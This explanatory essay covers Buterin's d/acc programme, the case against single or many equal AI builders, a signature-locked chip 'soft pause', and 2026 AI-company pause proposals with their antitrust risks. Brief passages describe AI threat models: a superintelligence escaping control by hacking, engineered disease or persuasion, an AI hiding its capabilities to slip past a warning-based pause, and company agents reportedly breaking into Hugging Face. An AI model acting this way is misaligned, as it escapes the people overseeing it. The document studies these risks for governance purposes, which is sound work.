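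*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), a reader's response, summarises the programme as favouring technology that helps defenders rather than attackers, and technology that a small group can use over technology that takes a large one. The name d/acc plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. Its best-known advocate is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos. Buterin shares much of the movement's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying useful technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He makes an exception for AI because it may be less like the printing press than like the arrival of a more intelligent species. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he put the chance of a terrible outcome such as human extinction at 8 or 9%.

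Neither *My techno-optimism* nor its 2025 sequel mentions *Coordination, Good and Bad*, so that essay's influence on d/acc can only be inferred from the arguments they share. The contact with AI safety is easier to document, because Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares of MIRI both commented on a draft of *My techno-optimism*. Tallinn's interest in blockchains went back to Alexander's essay.

### The case against a single builder

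One way to end the race to build AI is to have only one builder. *My techno-optimism* discusses a proposal for a multinational consortium that alone would build the most advanced AI. It also discusses the "pivotal act", in which somebody builds an AI to make one change that leaves the world easier to defend, and then stop. In the interview, Buterin fairly presented the case for such plans. A single builder has no rival pushing it to hurry and can switch the AI off if something goes wrong, and armies have less reason to rush AI into service.

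Buterin objects that the builder could become a world government that nobody can remove, whereas Alexander wanted his Gardener to be beyond challenge. Even despots have had to rely on officials and soldiers, who were often far away and sometimes disobeyed. AI could watch everyone at once, and robots would fire on a crowd if ordered to. Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with about 500 employees, and feared that similar tools would let 500 people, or five, control a whole country.

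OpenAI's board had sharpened this concern earlier that month by dismissing Sam Altman and giving no details of its reasons until employees threatened to leave en masse. Buterin thought the company had tried in good faith to restrain itself, but had ended up letting an unaccountable board of five make crucial decisions based on secret information.

People who accept a monopoly may also do so only because they expect to like the monopolist. Buterin suggested to 80,000 Hours that such people imagine rolling dice to choose which major government controls the world.

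To test the idea, he ran nine polls on three social media platforms, asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise highly advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or have it delayed by ten years for everybody. The possible monopolists included a company, a government and a multinational body. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven of them.

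Buterin acknowledged that each poll was small, but thought the uniform results made up for it. The uniformity is unlikely to be due to chance. If people had been evenly divided and the polls were independent, the probability of all nine favouring delay would have been 1 in 512. But uniform results can't correct a bias that all the polls share. The respondents probably found the polls because they followed Buterin or others in his circle, and many of them may distrust central power more than the public does. Some may also have voted in several polls.

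A ten-year delay for everyone would need someone to find and stop the people who carried on, and the polls didn't ask about such an enforcer. Voters who distrust a monopolist might distrust the enforcer too, so the polls are weak evidence that people would support a real pause. They do suggest that a plan to entrust AI to one body would meet resistance. Buterin wondered whether banning extremely advanced research outright and requiring all permitted models to be open source might be more popular than licensing a chosen few.

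### The case against many equal AIs

People who reject a single builder often prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI. Every country, and perhaps every company and person, would have its own AI, and none would be strong enough to dominate the others. Buterin agrees that this looks much healthier by the standards of ordinary political theory. He doubts whether it would last, partly because of his experience trying to maintain a similar balance within Ethereum.

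Ethereum's validators can choose between several programs, written by separate teams, that all follow the same rules. More than 70% of validators once ran the same program, Prysm. Finalising a block takes two thirds of validators, so a serious bug in Prysm could have finalised a false record. By late 2023 Prysm's share had fallen below 45%. A bug in a program with a 45% share can't finalise a false record alone, but it can still stop the network from finalising new blocks, because that takes only a little over a third of validators.

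According to *My techno-optimism*, this took deliberate, coordinated effort rather than market forces, with social pressure playing the role that competition authorities play elsewhere. So even a system with many centres of power needs its members to cooperate to stay that way. Prysm was also an easy case, because the programs are free and validators gave up little by switching, whereas the leading AI company would have to give up the advantage it had been working for.

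A bigger problem is that a small lead in AI may grow. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this depends on whether more capable AIs are better at improving themselves. If one AI is 10% more capable than another and both improve by 10% a year, the leader stays 10% ahead. But if the growth rate rises with capability, the lead widens. The table shows what happens if each system's growth rate is proportional to its capability, starting at 10% a year for the follower and 11% for the leader.

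| Year | Follower's capability | Leader's capability | Leader divided by follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 110 | 11 |

For years hardly anything seems to change, and then the leader becomes eleven times as capable as the follower. The follower still reaches every level about eleven months after the leader, but eleven months is now long enough for the leader to do things that the follower can't prevent. Growth like this can't continue, since the formula gives the leader infinite capability soon after year nine, and a shortage of chips or electricity would slow it down first. If improvements instead get harder to find as systems become more capable, the growth rate falls and the follower catches up. The strength of the case against polytheistic AI therefore depends on how strong the case is for accelerating returns.

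In Buterin's worst case, progress comes in a sudden jump. Whoever first discovers, say, how to increase computing power a hundredfold could use that power to find all the other improvements before anyone else.

Even a stable balance between superintelligent machines might leave people with nothing to decide. When Buterin asked readers to name an appealing future with such machines, they most often chose Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which people live in comfort while AIs called Minds run everything. Buterin thought the people in these novels were essentially pets. If civilisations compete at all, one that leaves decisions to its machines will outperform one that insists on human control, so each has a reason to give up that control. This is a multipolar trap in Alexander's sense, with human judgment as the value that competitors sacrifice.

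Buterin's preferred solution is to make people part of the superintelligence. Developers would first build tools that need constant human direction, then connect computers to brains, and perhaps eventually move human minds onto computers. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, compared this to building an aeroplane around a bird, which would contribute nothing and slow the plane down. He argued that the competition that made people adopt AI would soon make them drop the human part.

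Buterin answered that flying is easy to specify, while intelligence evolved partly for messy dealings with other people. Companies also build AI from text and video that people made, so in a way they are already building the plane around the bird. This is a reason to think people could contribute for a while, but it doesn't show that they could do so indefinitely. Buterin accepted that competition might eventually favour minds that were less and less conscious.

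### Making agreement less necessary

If one strong AI is dangerous and many equal ones are unstable, a natural response is to limit the damage any of them can do. Buterin's interest in this approach comes partly from Gitcoin, where donors who hated his negative contributions convinced him that groups find it much harder to agree on whom to punish than on whom to reward. But a perfectly neutral formula that only rewards would fund both sides of a war. Defensive technology avoids part of the problem because it can protect people without requiring them to agree on who the attackers are.

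He thinks that easy defence also makes freer governments possible. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and to referendums, and it could survive that way partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. The open steppes of Eurasia lacked that protection, and he considers their political history the opposite of Switzerland's. Where attack is easy, people either fight constantly or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

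In *d/acc*, the sequel to the first essay, Buterin (2025) gives the clearest illustration, an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that detect the virus. About 60% put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect four others, and that people who take precautions neither catch the disease nor pass it on. The disease then dies out only if more than 75% of people take precautions. At 60%, each infected person still infects 1.6 others, so the disease spreads. If filters have already halved transmission, the threshold falls to 50%, and at 60% each infected person infects only 0.8 others. The plan still depends on cooperation, but it can now work with almost half of people refusing, up from almost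 a quarter.

*My techno-optimism* extends the approach to other kinds of attack:

- Against disease, it recommends filters, early detection in waste water, and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Against war and disaster, it favours infrastructure that keeps working when international supplies stop.
- Against hackers, it wants secure hardware and ways to prove facts about yourself without revealing who you are.
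- Against deception, it points to Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that displays corrections approved by users across the political spectrum. Like Gitcoin's newer funding formula, it gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree.

Some of these tools are hard to classify. Knowledge that helps make a vaccine may also help make a pathogen, and Buterin admits that the boundary between attack and defence is blurred. Deception is probably the hardest case for defenders, because a manipulator can easily measure whether people did what he wanted, while people trying to judge an argument may have no reliable way to tell whether it has misled them.

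These defences also need funding. Clean air and secure open-source software are public goods, so d/acc brings back the free-rider problem that quadratic funding was meant to solve. Still, cooperating to fund a defence is easier than cooperating on a ban, because one powerful developer can defeat a ban's purpose by ignoring it, while a free vaccine design works even if most of the world paid nothing towards it.

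Buterin has proposed deep funding as a way to share out the money. Jurors compare a small random sample of projects, two at a time, and say which contributed more to a particular result. Competing AI models estimate the rest, and the models that best match the jurors' answers determine the payments. He expects this to leave less room for corruption because the jurors make so few decisions. But each decision then affects more money, so there is more reason to bribe any juror who can be identified.

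Liability is another way to get people to invest in defence without first getting them to agree. Buterin would consider making the owners of computers or laboratories pay for damage if an AI hijacks their equipment. Suppose a data centre has a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost its owner $20 million and other people $500 million, and that preventing it costs $1 million. Without liability, the owner's expected loss is $200,000, so it would save money by doing nothing. With liability, its expected loss is $5.2 million, so it would buy the protection whatever other owners do. The incentive weakens if the damage could exceed everything the owner has.

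### The soft pause

Buterin wrote the sequel partly to answer a criticism he found compelling, that speeding up good technology would take too long unless somebody also slowed down the dangerous kind. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. He thinks a year of emergency effort can achieve as much as a century of complacent work.

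Under the proposal, manufacturers would build a lock into chips for industrial AI, leaving out consumer devices. It would work as follows:

1. Each week, three major international bodies decide whether AI computing may continue. At least one of them has no military ties.
2. If all three agree, each publishes a digital signature, possibly on a blockchain.
3. Every chip checks for the three signatures. If one is missing, the chip stops.
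4. The signatures don't name any particular device, so the same three unlock every chip in the world.

The last rule matters most because Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own forces from safety laws. Under this scheme, a body that wanted to keep one army's chips running would have to keep everyone else's running too.

He chose hardware as the legal test because other tests go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek then trained a very good one for about $6 million. Computing power, by contrast, has mattered through several generations of AI, particularly when a technique was new.

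Buterin does not analyse what the three bodies might do with their power, but we can infer it from the number of signatures required. The table compares his rule with two alternatives.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | Who can keep them running |
|---|---|---|
| All three | Any one body | Only all three together |
| Any two | Any two bodies | Any two bodies |
| Any one | Only all three together | Any one body |

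Because all three institutions must sign each week, one honest institution can stop AI that is about to cause a catastrophe, even if the other two have taken bribes. But one institution can also stop it by mistake. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to sign in a given week, because of a strike, a cyberattack or a lost key, there is about a 14% chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year.

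The rule would also let any one of the three bodies prolong a pause, because the chips would stay off until all three agreed to restart them. Buterin intends a pause to last at most one or two years, but nothing in the lock enforces that limit.

A body with a veto can also use it for extortion. Suppose AI computing is worth $10 billion a week to its owners. If one body demands $1 billion for its signature, the owners do better to pay than to lose the week, and the other two bodies can demand money as well. They might also make political demands, such as an end to sanctions. No group can run the chips without all three signatures, so every division of the $10 billion is in the core, and game theory doesn't predict who will get what. The threat is most believable from a body whose backers own few AI chips, since a shutdown hurts them least.

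If any two signatures were enough, no single body would have a veto, but the arrangement would become the three-player majority game, with its shifting coalitions. Buterin's rule avoids this because no two bodies can act without the third.

Collusion is harder under his rule than under an ordinary agreement, because the three bodies can't grant a friend an exemption. They could still agree to keep signing when they should stop, but all three would have to take part.

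The easier way to cheat is to own chips without the lock. Suppose a pause turns off 99% of the world's computing power and one government secretly holds half of the remaining 1%. Those chips would go from 0.5% of the world's running computing power to 50%. That government would gain from calling a pause even if there were no danger, so inspectors would have to look for old stockpiles and secret factories as well as check registered data centres.

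Coinlive reports that one critic called the plan naive because nobody would use the military to enforce it. Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but replied that nearly every proposal for dealing with very strong AI is difficult. It helps that few companies can make the most advanced chips, because inspectors could begin with their factories. But a country with its own chip industry could refuse to install the locks, and the three bodies would have no power over it, so the locks could enforce an agreement only on countries that had joined.

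The soft pause would also harm people outside the agreement. A hospital or research group that relied on large AI systems would lose them without having had a say, as would countries with no influence over any of the three bodies. The soft pause therefore needs a close look under the test drawn from Buterin's examples of collusion, even though it treats everybody alike.

### Equal limits, or victory first

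Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has a different plan for getting other countries to accept limits. As Buterin describes it, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to sign an agreement restricting its use of computing power. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race with those of central control. He would rather limit everyone equally and do the hard work of getting them to cooperate.

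The mathematical model of the AI race suggests that the plan to bring peace after victory could backfire by making the race itself more dangerous. If the other side learns that the winner intends to dictate terms, it has more to fear from losing, so enmity rises. When everyone's skill is public, a rise in enmity from 0.5 to 1 reduces the precautions of a team with a lead of 0.2 from 40% to 20%.

One advantage of Aschenbrenner's approach is that it doesn't depend on trusting the rival. If two countries promise equal restraint and one secretly breaks the promise, the honest one may lose everything, as in Pettit's example of the only country to keep its weapons. Buterin's lock partly addresses this, because no member can use locked chips while the others' are off. The problem remains for unlocked chips, and someone who thinks inspectors would miss a large secret stockpile has a reason to prefer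 a lead.

But a lead solves the problem only for the country that has it. China could adopt the same plan, and then each country would be racing to impose terms on the other. The promise in MolochDAO's postscript to win the race first and destroy it afterwards had the same difficulty.

### Short timelines and a single try

The criticism that prompted the soft pause is mainly that defences would take too long to build. On the timetable Buterin attributes to the critics, human-level AI is about three years away and superintelligence another three. Rebuilding ventilation systems and rewriting the world's insecure software would take much longer. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that his own estimates varied widely, giving some probability to five years, some to fifty and some to five hundred, so he thought it sensible to work on all these cases. He added that anyone who wants more time should know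 what they would use it for.

This is a good defence of working on air filters, but it doesn't show that they would help in the five-year case. Buterin largely concedes the point in the sequel by adding liability and the soft pause. Even these would gain only a little time. If superintelligence were six years away, a two-year pause would make it about eight. He also expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so a limit on industrial chips can't work for long.

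Critics also object that people may get only one try at building superintelligence. *My techno-optimism* cites the cleanup of London's smog and the ongoing repair of the ozone layer as reasons for optimism, and observes that one version of technology often causes a problem that the next version fixes. People were still around to fix those problems, but a superintelligence that escaped human control might not allow a second version.

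Buterin replies by asking how an AI would take over. It might hack computers, release an engineered disease, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other, and there are defences against each of these. But the AI can choose which routes to try. If it tried all three, and each defence independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be 73%. Defence would still be worthwhile, since the chance of stopping the AI would be much lower without it, but d/acc has to succeed in every area, including those where it has made the least progress.

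The soft pause could help if there were a warning before the catastrophe. In the interview, Buterin praised the British government's policy of learning to test AI models before regulating them heavily. He argued that governments that act too early make enemies and lose credibility they will need later. He admitted that nobody knows whether there will be a clear warning. A pause that depends on one is of little use against an AI that hides what it can do.

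Buterin argues against polytheistic AI on the grounds that a small lead may grow, but that possibility is a problem for d/acc too. If one developer could pull far ahead within months, defences that many people had built in the open might be obsolete before anyone finished installing them. In his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power", Buterin looks for ways to keep leads small. Knowledge has usually spread from leaders to followers as employees change jobs and rivals copy products. But companies can now let millions of people use a technology without letting any of them inspect or alter it. Buterin wants governments and engineers to spread technology deliberately, for instance by making products work with competitors' products.

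Spreading powerful technology also gives it to more people who might misuse it, and Buterin relies on d/acc to make that safe. Wider access and stronger defence therefore depend on each other. If defence falls behind, wider access becomes dangerous and the argument for a single controller gets stronger. If access narrows, whoever controls the best AI may also control the defences.

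## Agreements among AI companies to slow down: safety measure or cartel

If the leading AI companies slowed down together, none would have to fear that a careless rival would overtake it. But competitors who agree to hold back their products look like a cartel. In 2026 the companies began to propose such agreements in earnest, and consumers, officials and antitrust lawyers soon objected.

### What the companies proposed

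On 4 June 2026, just over three months after giving up its promise to pause alone, Anthropic made the first offer to slow down alongside other developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, says "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were a way to check that other leading developers had stopped. It also warns that AI may become able to design and build its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

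A coordinated pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check that the others had complied. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark admit that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who carried on in secret could take the lead.

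Whether the companies face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how well they can check on each other. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, a company gets 3 if both pause, 2 if both race and 4 if it races alone. Suppose that a company starts racing again if it discovers its rival cheating, so that both get 2. If the chance of discovery is q, cheating yields 4 − 2q on average, which is more than 3 only when q is below one half. When q is above one half, a company that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too, and the dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, which is true only while the companies can't check on each other reliably.

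Employees of AI companies then issued a statement on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the signatures that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), when there were 1,134, including 267 anonymous ones. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

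The statement's only request is that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the request in full. The statement includes no call for any company to slow down now, no threshold for doing so, and no request for an exemption from antitrust law. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. Others wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

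On 3 September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the companies to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They presented this as a stopgap, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

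Nine days later Amodei published his essay in favour of slowing down. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei suggested that the government could issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between rivals. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption.

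### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

Less than a week later, on 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in California. According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, and that the agreement would make their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

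The plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination had begun earlier, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that there was an agreement, because leaders of four companies can publicly agree that slowing down would be good without promising each other anything. An agreement would be much easier to prove if the companies actually paused.

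Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, without asking why the companies made them. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause has the same form as an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be promising each other to halt work on their products and keep them off the market.

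Even a court that did consider the companies' reasons might not accept safety as one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. It argued that competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition produces better results, and the engineers were asking the court to make an exception for their industry.

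The companies would be making nearly the same argument, since the reason for a joint pause is that competition makes AI dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any sale. But this is a difference of degree, because a bridge that collapses also kills people who never hired the engineer.

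Buterin's advice to judge intentions rather than actions conflicts with this part of the law. Judges have good reason to ignore intentions here, because almost any cartel can claim respectable ones. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that restricted competition. Under this rule, courts don't have to guess who is sincere, but they may condemn people who are.

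AI companies that lost an antitrust case over an agreement to slow down could owe private plaintiffs three times what the plaintiffs lost. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month for a year, their losses would total $240 million and the damages $720 million. A federal promise not to prosecute wouldn't remove the risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

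### One pause scheme in four versions

How serious the legal problem is depends on the design of the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most developed scheme in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
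3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to get developers to take part. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) assesses the antitrust risk of each. The last column adds each one's main practical weakness.

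| Version | What commits a developer | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Anyone can carry on |
| **Shared auditor** | A separate contract with the same auditor | Uncertain | One company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| **Formal agreement** | A contract with the other developers | High | A court might strike it down |
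| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None from obeying it | A government has to pass it |

The shared auditor is a clever compromise because the developers never sign a contract with each other. But each still promises to stop when a rival's model fails, so a court might treat the arrangement as an agreement between them anyway. Felstead thinks the companies could at least argue for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and the tests left no room for discretion.

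The scheme also has a loophole unrelated to antitrust. A company in last place has little to lose from a pause, so it might welcome its own model failing if that stopped the leaders. The auditor would need to check whether the leaders' models had the same dangerous capability before telling them to stop.

Formal agreements are the most likely to hold, but Felstead explains why they are also the easiest to challenge in court. For a pause to work, developers need to make a commitment, notify each other of failures, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. Each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

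An agreement among AI companies to slow down is hard to enforce for the same reason a cartel is. When sellers agree to charge $11 for something they used to sell for $7, each can gain by secretly charging $10, so the cartel has to monitor its members and punish cheats. A developer can likewise gain by secretly training a model while its rivals wait, so a slowdown agreement needs much the same monitoring and punishment.

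A price-fixing cartel tries to hide from its customers, whereas a pause reassures people only if outsiders can inspect it. Inspection makes a pause easier to sue over, but it also lets the public see whether the companies are doing anything besides pausing.

If the agreement is illegal, it may also fail to bind the companies. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so the other companies would have no remedy if one of them withdrew. The fish farmers had the same problem, because no king or court enforced their pact.

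### Ways to make it lawful

A statute that required developers to stop at specified danger levels would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. An earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), suggested changing a law that already protects joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Congress could make an exception for restrictions that respond to a specific danger, expire after a set time and are open to review.

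The federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could also say in advance what they would tolerate. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but companies can still ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it comments on a particular plan.

Most of the experts who answered the Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance of this kind. One doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition after the engineers' case, and feared that they would then have to weigh many other social goals too. Guidance wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit, because private plaintiffs don't need the agencies' permission to sue.

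The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over an antitrust waiver suggests. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Such projects can make AI safer without the companies agreeing to produce less, but they don't remove the pressure to hurry.

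### "Just stop", China and the moat

Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, has said that a company can simply stop. Legally, he is right. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in a decision a company really makes alone, and even the plaintiffs accept such decisions.

Anthropic replies that a pause by one company would change which company led but wouldn't give the world time to deliberate. Experience partly supports this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Yet Anthropic delayed its next model on its own in November 2026. Sinofsky's remark is therefore a good reply to a company that says it can do nothing without a waiver, but a weaker reply to one that fears stopping for a year.

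Some worry that Chinese developers would catch up if American companies paused. Anthropic's June offer applies only if leading developers in several countries stop, so this isn't a direct objection to it, but it does make the offer hard to take up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the offer as an extremely complex form of arms control. Favaro and Clark cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can verify such promises, but they concede that the inspections and trust behind treaties like it took decades to build.

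An agreement among only the four companies that endorsed a slowdown in September would be simpler, but the objection about China would apply to it much more strongly. These companies could still slow down by somewhat less than their lead and stay ahead. That might gain them months rather than years, and they would have to know how large their lead was.

Critics on both left and right have charged that the companies want to protect themselves from competition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and antitrust exemptions together (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In 2024 he voted against withdrawing the guidelines on collaboration, so he isn't hostile to every joint project. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies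 had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which is more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Karpf noted that Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei proposed the slowdown, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Lina Khan was Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair and comes from the other party. After AI leaders signed a "constitution" for policing themselves, she said that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

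An example shows why it is reasonable to suspect a cartel. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion a year from their models and spend $6 billion of it developing the next ones, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. Each makes a profit of $4 billion. If both stop development and keep their customers, each company's profit rises to $10 billion, so they would want this agreement even if AI were harmless.

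The earlier test for telling a trapped company from one that prefers to race was whether it would accept a binding agreement that stopped everyone. A company that wanted a cartel would accept it too, so it would be more revealing to ask what else the company would agree to. It could promise to spend the savings from the pause on safety research, to let outsiders decide when the pause ends, and not to raise prices until then. A company that mainly wanted safety would give up little it cared about by accepting these terms, while one that wanted the extra $6 billion would lose its reason for making the deal.

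The charge of entrenchment is also weaker against a pause that binds only the leaders, because such a pause lets everyone behind them catch up. Rules that apply to every developer are a greater threat to newcomers. If each developer had to spend $50 million on safety tests, that would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and half of revenue for one with $100 million.

### Who is left out of a pause

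Buterin and other d/acc writers do not appear to have commented publicly on the 2026 proposals. Buterin supports a pause that international bodies would control through hardware, but his support may not extend to one that companies would run. His examples of collusion raise questions that also apply to these proposals: who is left out, whether they gain or lose, and what would stop the members from using the agreement for something else.

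Almost everyone would be left out of an agreement to pause. Subscribers would wait longer for better models, and patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover. But these same people would be safer if the pause prevented a disaster. Unlike the customers in the price-fixing example, who only lost, they might gain far more than they gave up.

As a rough illustration, suppose a six-month pause makes an AI subscription worth $5 a month less, a loss of $30 per subscriber. American regulators typically value preventing a death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, it is worth paying $30 to reduce one person's risk of death by three in a million. Suppose the pause also delays medical advances that would save 100,000 lives a year. The delay would then lead to 50,000 more deaths, or about six for every million people in the world. To make up for both losses, the pause would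 have to reduce each person's risk of dying in an AI disaster by about nine in a million.

That is a low bar for anyone who shares Buterin's estimate of an 8 or 9% chance of a terrible outcome. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system, and someone who thinks the danger is close to zero will see only the drawbacks of a pause. A pause could even increase the risk if it let the least careful developers catch up, as Anthropic acknowledges. Whether a pause harms outsiders therefore depends mostly on whether it would reduce the danger, and we can't learn that by counting the coalition's members.

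Outsiders also have no easy way to refuse such an agreement. Subscribers can't switch to a rival if all the leading ones have stopped. A law would give some outsiders a say through their representatives, though not people in other countries, while a private contract would give outsiders a say only if the members chose to include them.

An agreement to pause could be harder to misuse if it named the dangerous capability that triggers the pause, expired unless an independent body renewed it, and forbade any discussion of prices or customers. Alaga and Schuett's ban on publishing related research needs care because it could keep dangerous methods from spreading but also prevent outside scientists from checking whether the danger was real.

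### Sharing information about copied models

Some agreements between AI companies involve sharing information rather than producing less. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation whose members have included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, it announced an agreement to share safety information, though Felstead found very few public details of how it worked. By April 2026, companies were also using the Forum to share information to counter model copying. A copier typically sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing one from scratch.

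The arrangement leaves out the copiers and anyone who would have used their cheaper models. Both groups lose, although it is hard to sympathise with copiers who broke a contract or used fake accounts, and customers might be safer without a copy that lacked the original's safeguards. But the companies would gain from less copying even if every copy were safe, so the arrangement protects their profits as well as the public.

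AI companies that share information about suspected copying of their models could also use it to exclude competitors. A company can warn the others about a pattern of suspicious questions and leave each to check its own records and decide what to do. But if they all agree to refuse the same customers, they could shut a legitimate start-up out of the market by accusing it of copying. They would reduce that danger by sharing only technical evidence, making their decisions separately and giving the accused a chance to respond.

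US antitrust law gives AI companies more room to share information about security threats than to agree on a pause. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. It is less clear whether the exemption covers sharing information about a customer who pays for every answer from a model and then trains another model on those answers.

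### Keeping a secret about encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about a different kind of restraint. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The weaknesses didn't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and both companies moved up their deadline for adopting those standards to the first half of 2027.

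Nearly all internet users are outside this arrangement, and most of them probably gain from it, because criminals can't exploit a method they don't know. But because of the secrecy, system operators can't tell which parts to replace first, and independent researchers can't check how serious the problem is. Unlike subscribers during a pause, operators can protect themselves without the companies' permission by adopting the newer standards.

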